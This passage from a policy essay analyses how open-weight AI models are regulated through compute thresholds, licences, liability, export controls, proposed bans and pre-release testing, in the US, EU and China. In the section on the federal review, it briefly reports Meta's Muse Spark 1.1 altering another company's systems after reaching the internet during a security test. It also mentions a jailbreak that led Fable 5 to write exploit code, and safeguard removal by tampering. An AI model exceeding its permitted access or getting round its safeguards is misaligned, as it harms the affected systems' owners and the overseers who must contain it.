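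The threshold may also exclude the strongest open-weight models. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than three times as many as in the worked example. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts, so the model could reach the threshold with less text. Even so, such a model could easily be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to either state law.

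New York's original bill was broader in that it included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. This would have covered some developers who get much of a frontier model's ability without paying for its training. Lawmakers later repealed that text and replaced it with a new article whose key definitions are closer to California's.

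Both laws also face opposition from the federal government. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Licences as private rules

A developer can impose conditions through a licence, which can cover people whom no AI law reaches. The German hobbyist might have no duties as a provider but still break a licence that forbids removing safeguards. But normally only the developer can enforce the licence. The cheated pensioners can't sue over a contract between the developer and the hobbyist, and the developer may see little point in suing a hobbyist. It is also unsettled how far copyright protects weights, because a machine calculates them.

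Xu and colleagues found that licence terms tend to disappear as people modify and republish a model. The EU's definition of an open-source licence may add to this, because it generally lets people redistribute a modified model under different terms. A developer who wants safety restrictions to last should use a licence that requires every later version to keep the same terms. This requirement won't stop a criminal, but it gives repositories and hosts a clear reason to remove a version that omits the terms.

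Licences probably work best on companies with something to lose. Someone running a model in secret can ignore a ban on fraud, but a hosting company with paying customers and a legal department is much less likely to ignore a requirement to monitor for it. Because most people use the largest models through hosts, such a requirement could restore some of the protection lost when the weights are published. A developer would have to draft it carefully to keep the EU's open-source exemption.

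### Who pays after harm

The Commission's guidelines don't deal with liability, so injured people have to rely mainly on general law. To win a negligence case, they usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. With an open-weight model, they may not be able to prove which model was involved. If they can, the developer will reply that it published a model with safeguards, and that the modifier and the user chose to do harm.

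The best answer to this is that the removal was foreseeable, since researchers have successfully tampered with every popular open-weight model they tested. Foreseeability alone may not be enough for liability, because it is also foreseeable that some buyers will misuse kitchen knives. But a developer that skipped tests its competitors run, or broke its own published safety framework, would be in a weak position. Duties that apply before release can therefore affect who pays for later harm.

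The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes some compensation claims easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a model for fun would probably qualify for the exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service might not.

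Liability alone can't ensure enough precaution, because defendants may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and that $2 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing is worth doing, because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But a developer with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the testing reduces its expected losses by only $250,000. A hobbyist has even less to lose. This is a strong argument for duties that apply before release, at least where the possible harm is much larger than the developer's assets.

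### Proposals for a safe harbour

A liability safe harbour protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025, called the RISE Act. It would shield developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, provided that the developers publish a model card and design specifications. The bill covers accidents in professional work, so it would do little to settle who is liable for harm caused by a tampered model.

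A legal safe harbor for open-weight models could protect developers from liability if they run agreed tampering tests, release in stages and publish the results. It would give companies a reason to run these tests, which few report doing. It would also help universities and small developers, who might otherwise keep a useful model private because they can't predict how a court would rule.

The main objection to protecting developers from liability is that victims bear the losses unless someone else pays. The tests are also immature, and a developer could earn protection by passing one even if an attacker defeats its safeguards a month later. Under a more cautious version, courts would presume that a developer who met the conditions had taken reasonable care, but victims could challenge this with evidence that the developer knew of a serious weakness. Developers could also pay into a compensation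 fund in exchange for protection, which would help victims when whoever modified the model can't be found or can't pay.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect developers from antitrust law. The leading American developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. To get it, they would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. People injured by the models could still sue. A predictable schedule could put evaluators under the same pressure as Moonshot's announced release dates, so a failed evaluation has to block the release even when customers are waiting for it.

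## Export controls, licences and bans on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. President Biden had requested the advice in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

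Waiting for evidence was reasonable advice in 2024, but the most convincing evidence about an open-weight model comes after its release, when it is too late to restrict that model. Monitoring can therefore only help a government decide what to do about later models.

In 2026 the US government tried or considered several kinds of restriction. People on both sides tend to call all of them "banning open models", but they affect different people at different times:

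| Measure | Whom it can reach | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling inputs (chips, remote computing, distillation) | Chip sellers, data centres, operators of closed services | Models that developers have already trained |
| Licensing publication | Developers in the government's own jurisdiction, before they upload the weights | Releases that have already happened |
| Banning use | Companies, repositories and hosts that have something to lose in that country | Private copies, and use in other countries |
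| Reviewing models before release | Developers who cooperate, or whom a law compels | A release that goes ahead anyway |

### How export law treats published weights

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that wants to export a controlled item applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department.

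With a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, these export rules don't cover unclassified technology or software that is already public. Material counts as public if it is posted on an open website and anyone may pass it on. The exclusion protects scientific publishing, and there is little point in controlling what everyone already has. But if the government controlled a model's weights, the developer would need a licence to send them to one laboratory abroad, and probably wouldn't need one to post them online for everyone. A gated download might not count as publication, so a cautious release could face stricter rules than an unrestricted one.

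The Biden administration kept the exclusion for published weights when it wrote the first export category for model weights in January 2025. While officials were still considering such controls, CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported early signs that they would base them on computing power, and the final rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gomes calls the exclusion a paradox because it left most open development outside the controls, but closed weights are the only ones a government can still keep from spreading. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in November 2026, without ever having enforced it.

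Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still be useful, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A good chokepoint is one that many people must pass through and few control. Advanced chips qualify because only a few companies can make them. A developer's decision to upload a model also qualifies, but only for a government with power over that developer. Downloads are a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can supply more for almost nothing.

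### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most dramatic use of export law in 2026 concerned two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

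On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

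The legal basis was unusual because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, and the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet doesn't necessarily count as exporting it.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But one of the eight was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so if the result is right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same with a Chinese model that the directive didn't affect.

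The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

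Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The shutdown and the repair were possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, they would probably have been outside export law. The government can therefore act most quickly against closed models, which are also the easiest to repair. In theory this gives a developer a reason to publish its weights, although few companies would give up the revenue from a closed model to avoid a rare government order.

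### Kimi K3 and the argument over a ban

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Within days, reports suggested that some US officials were considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare, and the ideas under discussion included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

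Officials objected to these models for several reasons. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Other officials worried about hacking, biological weapons, censorship or data reaching Beijing. A single ban is poorly suited to all of these concerns because they call for different remedies. A penalty for distillation should fall on the company that did it, even if its model is harmless. Nationality is a poor guide to hacking risk, since an American model with the same abilities is just as dangerous.

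On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter against broad restrictions on open models, arguing that open systems make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that the three leading American developers of closed models had not signed at first. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

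Many of the signatories had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run open models. Start-ups that build on these models also had a lot to lose. ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Harry Godfrey, who leads an association representing nearly 200 of them, called a ban an existential threat to hundreds of companies. A company can usually switch to another model, but if it has fine-tuned a Chinese one on its own data, it may have to redo much of that work.

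Some people have opposed open weights on economic grounds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" because he said they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and proprietary models would help defensive tools spread. Even if Ball is right about investment, this isn't a safety argument, and people who want frontier AI to develop more slowly might count it in favour of open weights.

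Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, with *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent this, and that the most dangerous model might be one its developer never publishes. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems.

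Amodei proposed three other measures: mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed; stricter enforcement against chip smuggling; and action against industrial-scale distillation. Critics thought these together amounted to a ban. In a headline, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Iaso (2026) argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that advocating something equivalent to a ban is advocating a ban.

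The effect of mandatory testing on open weights depends on what the tests would measure and what would happen to a model that failed. If a closed model and an open-weight model were equally good at hacking, the closed one could pass because of its filters and monitoring. If the testers assume that somebody will tamper with the open-weight model, it can pass only if it is not very dangerous without its safeguards. Until tamper resistance improves, mandatory testing would therefore prevent the most capable models from being open, which is much of what critics fear. The vast majority of models would face a delay and some paperwork. The dispute is about where to set the threshold. Anthropic would benefit from a low threshold because it sells closed models, while Nvidia benefits from having no threshold.

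### The federal review and open weights

President Trump had created a voluntary process for testing models on 2 June, ten days before the directive to Anthropic, with an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, these agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

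Developers may have to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That is nearly three times as long as Kimi K3's hosted stage. But the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. When the government required a licence from Anthropic, it used older export powers. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because any company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about receiving a similar letter.

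Few details of the review are public, but MacCarthy reported in August that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the start-ups. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong if it led to an exemption from testing. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems after reaching the internet during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it would make little sense to test that version less rigorously because more people will be able to change it.

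Opponents say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can still respond when it happens. The better reply is that a review can measure what a model could do without its safeguards while its developer can still keep the weights private. When testers find a problem in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, as Anthropic did. For an open-weight model, the main remedies are to remove the dangerous ability or not release the model, and both have to happen before publication. So a government that can review only some models has good reason to start with those whose developers plan to publish the weights.

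Including open-weight models would still leave gaps. The tests for a covered frontier model concern hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The threat of export controls would also have less effect on open-weight developers, since published weights are generally exempt, and it would have hardly any effect on Chinese ones. MacCarthy suggested making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, which foreign developers care about. He also hoped that talks between the United States and China, due to begin in September, would lead to cooperation on dangerous models.

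### Chips, remote computing and distillation

In November the administration adopted a binding rule, but it covers chips, not weights. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply such chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*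 (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

Rules like this mostly buy time. If training a model takes H chip-hours and the developer has n chips, the training takes about:

$$T = \frac{H}{n}$$

Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which is about nine days on 10,000 chips or nearly three months on 1,000. A developer also needs chips for experiments before the final training run, so the total delay could be much longer. But better training methods reduce the number of chip-hours needed, and a developer can get around the rule if it finds enough chips elsewhere.

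Tighter chip controls might result in fewer and weaker Chinese models, but they could also have the unwelcome effect of increasing the share released with open weights. A shortage of chips gives developers such as Moonshot a reason to publish their weights and let other companies host the models.

Distillation is harder to control, because the input is text. The operator of a closed service can cut off suspicious accounts, and a government can help by sharing information between companies or penalising the companies responsible. These measures don't remove what a model has already learned, and they don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can distil on their own machines. If American companies release the weights of more capable models, as many people in Washington want them to, they will also give foreign rivals better models to distil.

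### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a question under the First Amendment, which makes it very difficult for the government to require people to get permission before they speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting it on a website counted as export. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post such programs for a course, challenged the rules. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government may consider what the code can do when deciding how to regulate it.

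This reasoning fits weights less well than source code, because people write and read source code, while a computer calculates weights and nobody can read much from them directly. Still, researchers learn from studying weights, and a developer who trains a model to answer in a certain way may be expressing a view. A court could accept all of this and still allow restrictions on a model that can break into a hospital's network, as long as the restrictions targeted that ability and not the views in the model's answers.

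If weights are speech, a licensing system would need strong procedural protections, like those the Supreme Court required in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove the case there, and the court had to rule promptly. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. This seems wise, since a system that a court strikes down after two years would leave developers uncertain for that time and then protect nobody. The protections would also make licensing fairer. The June directive took effect immediately and did not explain the security concern, which would be hard to defend as a way of licensing publication.

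Sanctions on Chinese models could face a different legal problem, because the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials". In 2020, that exemption helped TikTok and its users win court orders against the first attempt to ban the app. It is uncertain whether the exemption covers model weights.

### Countries that depend on open models

The June directive showed governments outside the United States and China the risk of depending on a foreign company for access to an AI model. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening because of a dispute between an American company and the US government. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't face that risk.

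According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They will build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. If the United States stops its companies from publishing weights, these users will probably choose Chinese models, and the restriction will reduce American companies' influence without slowing China. According to another article in Just Security, export controls would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. That article recommends judging each model separately.

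These arguments are strong against a general ban but weaker against restrictions on a few very dangerous models, because a health ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language can use a less capable one. The difficulty is that nobody can take an open-weight model away, which appeals to the ministry but worries people who fear misuse.

Open weights also provide less independence than they seem to. The ministry can keep its copy of Kimi K3 forever, but Moonshot doesn't have to publish a successor. Running even a free model at scale also takes advanced chips, and the November rule requires a US licence for most of those sent to Brazil or Indonesia, large countries that might well want to run their own models.

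### China's position

China supports open weights but has begun to build a system that could restrict them. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies had until 15 November to comment, but they must register exports of these technologies while the ministries finalise the list. The proposal excludes technology that is already open source or otherwise public.

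The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *China restricts or prohibits exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026). That would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. A parameter count is easy to check but a crude measure of danger, since a well-trained smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one.

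Under China's draft export rules, developers that want to publish a restricted model would get a licence automatically. Xinhua's *Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue* (2026) describes the aim as letting exports go ahead almost as soon as companies declare them. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would also count as exporting the technology, though a licence for that might not be automatic, while offering the model to foreigners through an API or app wouldn't count as an export. Under both the Chinese draft and American law, it can be easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer.

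The spokesperson said China wants to prevent the loss of control and improper spread of AI while encouraging open source, and promised to support countries in the Global South. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with the technology exports they need for joint projects. This gives China a way to win influence through open models, and the sovereignty argument helps.

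Even when licences are automatic, the government learns what a company is about to publish, and officials could later start refusing permission without designing a new system. So far they have shown little sign of wanting to. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the comment period was still open. But the draft would also ban exports of some technologies outright, including AI systems that generate malicious code and keep changing it. If a general-purpose model became good enough at this, the ministry would have to decide whether the ban or the preference for open source should take priority.

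### When the weights are already on mirrors abroad

Suppose a company outside the United States publishes a model that can break into poorly defended networks by itself. Within a day, people have copied it to other repositories, file-sharing networks and private drives in dozens of countries. The US government then concludes that the model is too dangerous.

Chip controls can't affect this model's training, which is already finished. They might delay its successor and make it harder for someone in a country short of chips to offer the model as a large commercial service. They would barely affect a group that needs only twenty or so chips for a few days. Action against distillation also comes too late, even if the developer trained the model on answers stolen from another model.

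A licensing rule would have even less effect on the original release, because the developer did not need American permission. The rule could stop an American company from publishing a modified version, even one with added safeguards, while people abroad could continue to publish versions without them. Only the developer's own government could have prevented the release, by refusing a licence. China's choice between automatic and genuine licensing may therefore matter more for Chinese open-weight models than anything Congress does.

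A ban on use would have more effect. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which must all obey American law. He compares a ban with laws on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some criminals break them. Tony Peng, a journalist whom he quotes, disagrees, arguing that a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

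Both views are partly right, and which is closer to the truth depends on the model's size. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without a hosting company or rented chips, so a ban on hosting it would seriously inconvenience most people in the United States, including many criminals. A 20-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop, so the ban would mainly affect people who wanted to obey it. In either case, the ban would affect some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate an intrusion into its systems. A sensible ban would exempt this kind of work.

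American courts faced a similar problem in 2000, when film studios sued a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that got around the copy protection on DVDs. The magazine argued that a court order would be futile because the program was already widely available online. The judge admitted this troubled him but issued the order anyway, and an appeals court upheld it. The program remained easy to find. A government could probably win such a case against an American website that hosts dangerous weights, but the order would probably have just as little effect on copies elsewhere.

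The best argument for a ban in this situation is that it might influence the next release. A developer that expects to lose its American customers if it publishes a dangerous model has a reason to test the model first. But this works only if the government announces the rule in advance and applies it to American developers too. Otherwise foreign companies will see it as protectionism and have no reason to think a safer model would get better treatment.

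A pre-release review can no longer stop Kimi K3, but testing the model is still worthwhile. Government testers can now download the weights and tamper with them as thoroughly as any attacker could, which they couldn't do before the release. They can then tell software companies and hospitals which kinds of flaws the model is best at finding, so that these organisations can fix those flaws first.
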